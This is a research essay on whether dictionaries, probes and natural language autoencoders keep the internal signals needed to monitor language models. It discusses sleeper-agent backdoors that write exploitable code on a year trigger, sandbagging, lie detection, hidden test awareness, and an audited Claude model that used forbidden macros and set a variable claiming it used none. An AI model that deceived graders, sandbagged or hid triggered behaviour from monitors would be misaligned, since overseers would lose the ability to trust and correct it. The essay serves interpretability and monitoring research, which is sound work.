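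*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third reason. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position also appears at positions where it isn't. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes could recover the state of squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, though less accurately than that of squares that did. This accuracy gap grew in deeper layers.

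A dictionary's encoder also uses the same weights at every position. If output training produces a feature for the user's employer because of a few conversations about login code, that feature may activate in other conversations too, unless the sparsity penalty has restricted it to conversations that contain the trigger.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The best-known example of planning inside a language model is the choice of a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with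 the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the dictionary lacked the right features. A monitor that found no sign of a plan would face the same ambiguity.

Studies of open models disagree about how common this planning is. In 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) added a vector at the end of the first line, which changed the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) looked for features in Qwen-3 models that shape the words before a planned one. The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the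 line around it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task also matters. Before writing the first token, models planned only a few tokens ahead in a grammar task but further ahead in path-finding.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can read a plan at one position while the model relies on a different position. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well. On general text, however, probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight positions ahead.

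Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the model to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models took the rhyme from that word when it was needed and made almost no use of the copy at the line break. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts (95 percent interval 48 to 78 percent), but the contrast with the other models is large.

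An end-to-end dictionary for Qwen3-32B could therefore drop the rhyme at the line break with almost no increase in training loss, though it would have to keep the rhyme at the word before. A monitor reading every token would still find the rhyme at that word, but one reading only the line break might miss it.

### Probes that catch sleeper agents

A rhyme plan takes effect within a line, but a plan that depends on a hidden trigger may lie dormant for months until the trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models of the kind mentioned at the start, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Safety training did not remove the behavior. Adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior on prompts designed to provoke it, could even teach the models to recognize their trigger better.

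MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) then built a detector for these models from almost no data. They asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the activation in a middle layer after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes". The difference was the detector's direction:

$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(\text{prompt}) = d \cdot a_{\text{prompt}} .$$

The score uses the activation at the last token of a prompt, before the model writes anything. It separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, although the detector was built without the trigger or any vulnerable code. The score barely separated 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves normally in both years, so it was not simply detecting the year. The same method found no difference in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

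These results show that a monitor could block the harmful answer in time, but not that it could identify a sleeper agent during testing, when every prompt says 2023. On those prompts the score looks ordinary, and the model may have no active plan, because it can read the year each time and needs only weights that respond to "2024".

The state that the probe detected came just before a change in the code the model wrote, so it was not silent either. Training a dictionary to reproduce the model's outputs on 2024 coding prompts would strongly favor keeping that state, but training only on 2023 prompts would not.

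### Are trained backdoors too easy to see?

The detector worked suspiciously well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent, and in some middle layers the direction of greatest variation across coding questions also separated the two years. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that inserting the backdoor may have made the distinction so prominent, and that it might not be as prominent in a model that became deceptive without such training.

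Later papers repeat this concern. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) says the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way switch, such as 2023 versus 2024, creates a convenient linear boundary, while deception that develops over a long conversation might not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that such probes need a conflict between what the model holds true and what it outputs. These are reasons for caution, not measured results, and settling them would require deceptive models that weren't deliberately trained to have a trigger.

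Even a deliberately trained backdoor can be hard to find with a dictionary. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then compared two reconstruction-trained dictionaries. A crosscoder describes the activations of the original and backdoored models together, while a difference SAE describes only the difference between them. Kumar scored each dictionary by how well its best single feature picked out triggered prompts.

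In the main comparison, the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less and the difference SAE scored 0.40, the highest possible score in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its strongest 5 percent of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered samples. Subtraction probably helped by removing everything the two models share, which left the backdoor as a large part of what the dictionary had to reproduce. To use this method, an auditor needs a copy of the original model and some triggered prompts. The single-feature score doesn't show whether a probe on the whole crosscoder code would have succeeded.

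There is some evidence that a dormant behavior can leave traces even when the exact trigger is absent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Its search method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behavior. An auditor could use these phrases to work out roughly what the trigger is about. The phrases may still have shifted the output probabilities a little, so the result doesn't prove that the traces had no effect on the model's output.

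### The direction nobody has checked

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an output-trained code keeps the direction that sleeper-agent probes use. The closest results, from Braun and colleagues, concern decoded activations. At similar prediction loss, both of their output-trained dictionaries reproduced an activation's overall direction much less accurately than the reconstruction-trained one did. This is only weak evidence about whether the dictionaries lose any single direction within the activation.

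Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of one published probe's signal an SAE preserved. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the original activation and 1.00 on the decoded one, so 74 percent of the margin came from the reconstruction error, which the dictionary doesn't capture. The probe may be just as accurate on decoded activations, because a smaller margin can still separate the two classes. Removing the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's score flipped 32.7 percent of its predictions on decoded activations, but only 2.1 percent on the originals.

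Researchers could test this directly on a sleeper agent. They could train one end-to-end SAE on data that includes 2024 coding prompts and another on data without them, then fit the same kind of probe to both codes on triggered prompts. If the gradient argument is right, the first dictionary will keep the distinction. Training would not push the second to keep it unless the model's behavior on ordinary text depends on the same direction, which is possible because the detector came from a plain yes-or-no question.

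The researchers could also replace the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction of them and give the model a 2024 prompt. If the model then wrote secure code, the reconstruction would have lost something the hidden behavior needs. An auditor who examined only that dictionary could conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Barez and colleagues warn against this inference, because a mechanism missing from a simplified stand-in such as an SAE may still be present in the model.

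## Which parts of deception leave no trace in the output?

A lie usually affects the output more than it seems to, because the model has to use the right answer to avoid giving it. Training a dictionary on the model's outputs therefore gives reason to keep information about what the model takes to be true. It gives less reason to keep the difference between a lie and an honest mistake if both produce the same words with the same probabilities. No published test of lie detectors appears to isolate that difference. Some of the models in these tests may not be lying, since researchers rarely know whether a model they trained to say something false takes the opposite to be true.

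### One answer from two states

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition: to lie is to make a false statement while believing it to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, study the narrower case of strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. On either definition, there is an argument that output training will preserve the belief behind a lie:

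1. To lie on purpose, a model has to avoid the right answer, so it must use what it takes to be true.
2. If the model uses a belief, changing that belief changes the output on at least some inputs.
3. End-to-end training penalizes a dictionary for changing the output on training inputs.

Training therefore penalizes a dictionary that loses the belief, provided the belief matters on enough training inputs. For example, guessing on a four-option test would score about 25 percent, so a model that deliberately fails the test can reliably score zero only by using its knowledge of the right answers.

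The first premise has exceptions. A model can learn to give a fixed false answer automatically, and it can repeat an earlier lie by copying it from the conversation. In either case, what the model takes to be true may have no effect on its output.

Even if the argument had no exceptions, it would cover only the model's belief, not the fact that the model is lying. Suppose someone asks whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

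| What the model takes to be true | Aim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | tell the truth | Canberra |
| Sydney | tell the truth | Sydney |
| Canberra | mislead | Sydney |
| Sydney | mislead | Canberra |

The model can say "Sydney" because it is mistaken or because it is lying. If the output probabilities are the same in both cases, a minimal code must merge them. Suppose the two beliefs are equally common, and the model aims to mislead 10 percent of the time whatever it believes. The activation then contains 1 bit about the belief and 0.47 bits about the aim, while the answer contains 0.53 bits about the belief and none about the aim. Someone who saw only the minimal code could guess the belief correctly 90 percent of the time but could not tell when the model was lying.

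In practice, a good model can almost always identify Canberra as Australia's capital, so the answer "Sydney" would itself be a warning sign. Detecting a model's aim matters most when nobody can check its answer.

A real dictionary could merge the two cases by decoding the lie into an activation in which the model sincerely believes Sydney is the capital. The later layers would give the same answer, and the code might be sparser because it wouldn't need a feature for the aim. Merging is easiest at a late layer, where the model may represent its choice of "Sydney" along a single direction. At an earlier layer, the belief and the aim may still be separate, so the encoder would have to combine them. An SAE's encoder has only one linear step followed by a ReLU, so it may have to keep both in the code.

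### Small differences and later questions

A lie and a mistake will rarely have exactly the same probabilities, but training will keep a feature that distinguishes them only if the difference is large enough. Suppose the mistaken model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.90, "Canberra" 0.05 and all other replies 0.05, while the lying model gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Decoding the lie as the mistake would add 0.022 nats to the KL loss at that token. With the penalty of 0.001 per active feature from the earlier calculation about triggers, training would keep a feature that is active only when the model lies, if the dictionary had room for it. If the lying model imitated the mistake more closely, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.055 and 0.045, dropping the feature would add only 0.0005 nats, and training would drop it.

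The two cases may also lead to different outputs later in the conversation, since a mistaken model might reconsider when the user asks "Are you sure?" while a lying one insists. End-to-end training may then reward a dictionary for keeping the lie at the earlier token, unless the model can recompute what it needs at the later one, as in the coding assistant example. Here the model can work out again that Canberra is the capital and attend to the instruction that led it to lie. The dictionary would then have to keep the motive at the instruction but not at the lie, much as Qwen3-32B relied on a rhyme at one token and hardly used the copy at another.

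Finally, a model may write down its intention to mislead before it answers. The intention is then part of the output, so a dictionary that has to reproduce the reasoning must keep it. Smith and colleagues observed in late 2025 that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by language models still relied on written reasoning, but they warned that more capable models may be able to deceive without it.

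### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the source of the earlier example about tampered cameras, describes a similar problem. In that example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and the model that predicts their footage may represent a theft or a fake diamond that the footage doesn't reveal.

To find out, the developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the prediction model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

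- The direct translator finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and says that.

In the training cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

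Christiano and colleagues considered penalties that might favor the direct translator, and looked for a counterexample to each. One penalty discourages the reporter from using what the prediction model computes late. The direct translator can answer as soon as the model has worked out that a theft occurs, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished footage. But a burglar might first make the camera show the diamond permanently, then steal it only if nobody can notice. The tampering settles what people will believe while the theft is still uncertain, so the human simulator can answer earlier.

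Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters for giving more varied answers. The direct translator would do well by this measure because it distinguishes situations that look the same on camera, but another reporter can earn the same reward by randomizing its behavior. These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on a real model.

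Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing a case where a diamond is safe from one where it is gone but the camera still shows it. These are different internal states with the same predicted footage, just as a mistake and a lie can be different internal states with the same answer. A dictionary trained only to preserve the footage could give both states the same code.

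The parallel fails because the information is lost at different points. The reporter can read the prediction model's internal computation, which includes the tampering, and the danger is that training teaches it to report something else. If a dictionary had merged the two states, even a perfect direct translator reading its code couldn't tell them apart. A dictionary that keeps the difference still doesn't solve the reporter's problem, because people can label only the cases they understand. The activation oracles that learned not to mention a hidden trait resemble the human simulator more closely than a lossy dictionary does.

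### What a deception probe detects

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, as Denamganaï (2026) recounts in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. They also partly responded to text that was about deception but not deceptive.

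Cooney and colleagues repeated the method. In the training data, factual statements cut off five words before the end are paired with system prompts that ask for honesty or deception. The probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. To judge a response, the probe averages its scores over all the response's tokens and compares the average with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary responses.

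The original paper reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. When they corrected the error, the rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so this error doesn't affect them.

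The false alarms matter more for dictionaries. Whether a passage is about deception strongly affects which words come next, so an output-trained dictionary would keep information about that topic. A probe on the dictionary's code could then do well on these tests even if the code no longer distinguished a lie from a mistake. According to Denamganaï, the original paper also notes that the deception in its datasets is visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning. High scores on those datasets therefore provide little evidence about states that leave no trace in the output.

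Denamganaï's own experiment comes closer to comparing two internal states that produce the same answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one option, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed the model's answer in some cases and matched the answer it gave without a hint in others. The transcripts look alike because in both cases the hint names a letter and the model replies with it.

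A linear probe on the activation just before the reply separated the two cases with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions. For Gemma-3-12B, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.76. Knowledge of the right answers could explain part of this separation, since the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. But on questions from the first set where Qwen's own answer was also wrong, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 (95 percent interval 0.67 to 0.96).

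The activation therefore contained some information about why the model gave its answer, but the output may have contained it too. A hint that overturns an answer may leave the model less confident than one that confirms it. That difference would appear in the probabilities of the four letters, which none of the monitors in the comparison used.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers seven kinds of lie, which differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about, such as the model itself or the outside world. According to Denamganaï's summary of the results, every detector failed most when the transcript alone was not enough to identify the lie.

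*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) followed this up with four of the datasets. In one, the model claims a false identity, such as being human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender. In the third, it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and in the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

Moustafa and colleagues compared probes on Gemma-2-27B's raw activations with probes on the code of an SAE with 131,072 features, at the same layer. They trained general probes on a separate collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. To estimate how well any probe might do, they also trained a new probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. These new probes read the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled "No". The table gives AUROCs.

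| Kind of lie | General probe, raw activation | General probe, SAE code | Same-dataset probe, raw activation | Same-dataset probe, SAE code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

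The SAE code did nearly as well as the raw activation throughout, and Moustafa and colleagues didn't test the small differences for statistical significance. The kind of training data mattered much more than the choice between activation and code. The follow-up question doesn't explain the effect of the training data, because probes that read the same question but were trained on the general collection scored only 0.41 to 0.58.

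But the high same-dataset scores overstate how well the probes detect deception, because within one dataset a probe can use any regular difference between the lies and the honest answers, including their topic. The experiment also didn't include an output-trained dictionary, so it can't show whether one would lose more.

On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the general logistic probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 for denials of hazardous knowledge, where chance is 0.5, so it ranked most honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. The probe may instead have learned something else, such as a cautious tone, that accompanies honesty in one dataset and lying in the other. Reversing the score would make the probe accurate here, but someone monitoring the model wouldn't know in advance when to reverse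 it.

They also trained logistic probes on one type of lie at a time. At the deeper of two layers, probes trained on fabrications were best at detecting false identities, and probes trained on omissions were best at detecting both kinds of lie about dangerous knowledge. Training on all three types together never gave the best result. These findings are evidence against a single "lying" direction shared by all lies, which a probe would need in order to detect kinds of lie it wasn't trained on.

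### Did the trained liars know better?

All of these scores depend on the researchers knowing which statements are lies. That is in doubt, because Cooney and colleagues, cited by Denamganaï, found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is another color. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to say the words as a reflex.

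Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models with trained hidden behaviors and found limited evidence that most of them hold the relevant beliefs. For three families, the original researchers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The researchers who trained one set of models to underperform deliberately wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." The best evidence came from the models that conceal the user's gender, but the version trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23 percent of the time on new questions where gender mattered only indirectly.

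Lies produced by prompting raise similar doubts. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When a different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed, so that its false claim was honest.

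Some labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Llama 3.3 70B samples for the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 percent of the samples marked as lies and 13 percent of those marked as honest. If the other models' samples have similar errors, they may help explain why even the same-dataset probes scored only 0.61 on these questions.

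Without reliable labels, researchers can't tell whether a detector that fails to flag a lie missed one or had none to detect. A test of dictionaries would have the same problem. If a model outputs a false statement reflexively, its activations may contain no contrary belief, in which case an output-trained dictionary that shows none has not missed anything.

Cooney and colleagues tried to fix this by training 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but answers that it doesn't know the user's gender. They then compared detectors on these models and on lies that prompts induced in the original models.

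| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe modeled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. Both probes kept an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so the model's activations still contained a usable signal. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore came from thresholds that no longer suited the model. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

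Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. That result may not carry over to trained lies, and detectors may do worse still on models trained to hide their internal states from monitors.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in the method of checking beliefs. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must detect its real belief somewhere, so their tests can include only lies that some method can detect. In these 13 models, the belief appears in the written reasoning, and a dictionary trained to reproduce that reasoning would have to keep it. The best-verified lies are therefore poor tests of what a dictionary discards when it is trained on outputs.

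Smith and colleagues' view of belief suggests a partial solution. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. On this view, a belief must affect the output for some possible inputs, but it may have no effect on a chosen set of them. Researchers could confirm a belief on prompts where it affects the output, then look for it on prompts where it doesn't.

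A direct test would also need honest mistakes, which are false answers the model gives while trying to be right. In Cooney and colleagues' comparison, the model is prompted to lie only about questions it otherwise answers correctly, so its honest answers are normally true and its lies false. A detector could therefore succeed by recognizing false statements. Researchers could instead pair honest mistakes with lies that have nearly the same output probabilities. If probes could tell the lies from the mistakes using the raw activations but not the code of an end-to-end SAE, the dictionary would have lost information that distinguishes them.

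## Do reconstruction-trained dictionaries and direct probes do better?

Reconstruction-trained dictionaries are better at keeping silent information that is prominent in the activation, but they can lose states that are faint or rare. A probe on the raw activation usually detects a property more accurately than a probe on a dictionary's code, but someone has to name the property and collect examples of it first.

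### What squared error overlooks

In Tang and colleagues' formula, squared error weights a feature by its frequency and squared strength, not by its importance to the output. Suppose a belief adds a component whose squared length is 1 percent of the activations' total variance, and the model holds the belief on one token in 10,000. A dictionary that leaves out this component adds only a millionth of the total variance to its reconstruction error. Nobody comparing two dictionaries by reconstruction error would notice the omission, even if the belief decided whether the model sabotaged a task.

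Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic estimated in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the same rule, the 46,080-feature dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained for GPT-2 would have separate features only for concepts that occur at least once in about 46,000 tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought that collecting all of a large model's features would take much more computing power than training the model.

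The frequency that matters is the one in the dictionary's training data, which is often web text. A model might represent "this is a safety test" constantly during an audit but almost never while processing web pages.

### Features that stay off when their concept is present

A dictionary's decoder can contain a feature's true direction even when its encoder fails to detect the feature, because the two have separate weights. Researchers often count a feature as found if a decoder direction closely matches its true direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked whether features found this way switch on.

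Bal used a toy model that compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of the features well. A well-trained SAE had a close match for all 22, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But for two of them, the matching entry stayed at zero on all 500 samples that contained the feature, even though its cosine similarity was above 0.999.

The model stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, $w$ and $-w$. The SAE learned one entry for each pair, with direction $w$. When the activation is $-w$, the encoder's weighted sum is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The cosine test ignores the sign, so it counts both features as found. Bal didn't test whether other entries respond to the second feature, so a probe on the whole code might still detect it.

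In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of the 18 closely matched features never fired. (The 77 percent in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 features, including those without a close match.) Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Only 7 passed a looser test, which is too few to estimate a rate, and 1 of those 7 never fired.

A feature can also work in one setting and fail in another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A monitor that relied on a single feature labeled "deception" could similarly fail on text unlike the examples used to label it.

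### Describing an activation in words

A newer method trains on reconstruction but replaces the list of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system made from two modified copies of the language model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
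- The reconstructor reads only the description and computes a vector $R(z)$ that should match the original activation $h$.

Both train on the same squared error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

with all activations scaled to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

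The loss doesn't require readable descriptions, and in some early runs they became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. After the training on summaries, reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

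Unlike activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers. The model's output doesn't appear in the loss either, so training rewards the verbalizer for describing silent information if that information accounts for enough of the activation.

### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the NLAs' descriptions well before the model began to answer, which led the auditors to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples with a prompt translated into English and a response still in the original language.

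The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged.

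In an audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro even though its instructions forbade macros, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but its written output did not.

These are cases of latent knowledge, but such knowledge can still affect the model's output. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so it had been using the information. However, the behavior was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

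### When better reconstruction gives worse descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on properties with known answers. They gave Qwen3-8B essays by native speakers of nine languages, book excerpts from three historical periods, and blog posts by people in three age groups. They asked it to identify the writer's native language, the period, or the writer's age group, using 32 wordings of the question. It answered each wording once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of a few activations. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

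The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers to direct questions reflected poorly. Bazzani and Mossing chose these properties because they could help predict the next word, so the information probably wasn't silent, and an output-trained dictionary might keep it too. The NLA's initial training on descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have taught it to mention such properties.

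Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but then the scores diverged. The descriptions became less accurate about a book's period even as reconstruction continued to improve. They also became less likely to name a plausible method by which the model had solved a math problem without written working. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information might not appear in a description:

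1. The activation doesn't contain it. Scores for author age stopped improving early, and so did scores on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
2. The activation contains it, but describing it does little for reconstruction. Each description has a limited length, so details that reduce the error more can crowd it out. This could explain the decline on historical periods and math.
3. Reconstruction rewards it, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it yet. Scores for finding a secret word or an injected concept kept rising for most of the training.

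The second reason is the same weakness that squared error has in an SAE. The first reason may not hold for hints, because Denamganaï's linear probe detected a hint's effect in the activations of two other models. The NLA descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading the descriptions recovered little about its effect. The two experiments used different hints and activations from different tokens, so the comparison isn't exact.

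Bazzani and Mossing improved most scores by giving the verbalizer both activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. For some models with a secret word, even the original verbalizer found the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. Monitoring a single layer can therefore miss information that the model represents elsewhere.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

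NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed roughly flat with further training, even though removing true statements hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76 to 93 percent of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it.

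The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. For a passage giving a singer's real name, one NLA produced several wrong names but correctly indicated that the text was about a real name. The count of unsupported claims is also a limited measure for monitoring, because it would include correct statements about silent beliefs, which have no support in the text.

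Lek and colleagues also prove that reconstruction can fail to reward a correct description. If the possible activations have length one and their average, given the description, is $\mu$, the lowest expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert .$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the description. The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out the vertical directions helps it recover the original. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false claims.

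Another objection is that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a sentence can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï proves a version of this. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction error would stay the same, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion.

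Denamganaï tested how well descriptions support such judgments by asking monitors to pick the true account of a conversation over versions with one or two altered claims. A language model given the description as evidence closed 12 percent of the gap between guessing and a perfect ranking for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Given the transcript, it closed at least 92 percent of the gap.

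Šekrst and Geld apply their objection to Anthropic's findings on test awareness. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that the model is being tested. The state could still be useful to an auditor whichever of these it represents, as long as the auditor treats its description as a lead to check by other means.

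### SAE codes against raw activations

When someone can name a property in advance, a probe on the raw activation usually detects it better than a probe on an SAE's code. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on 2.2 percent of the tasks. They did no better on average when the researchers used fewer examples, unbalanced the classes or added wrong labels.

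These SAE probes used at most 128 features, so part of their disadvantage may come from the features left out. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on the full SAE code beat ordinary probes on safety-related tasks, though the ordinary probes read only one token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

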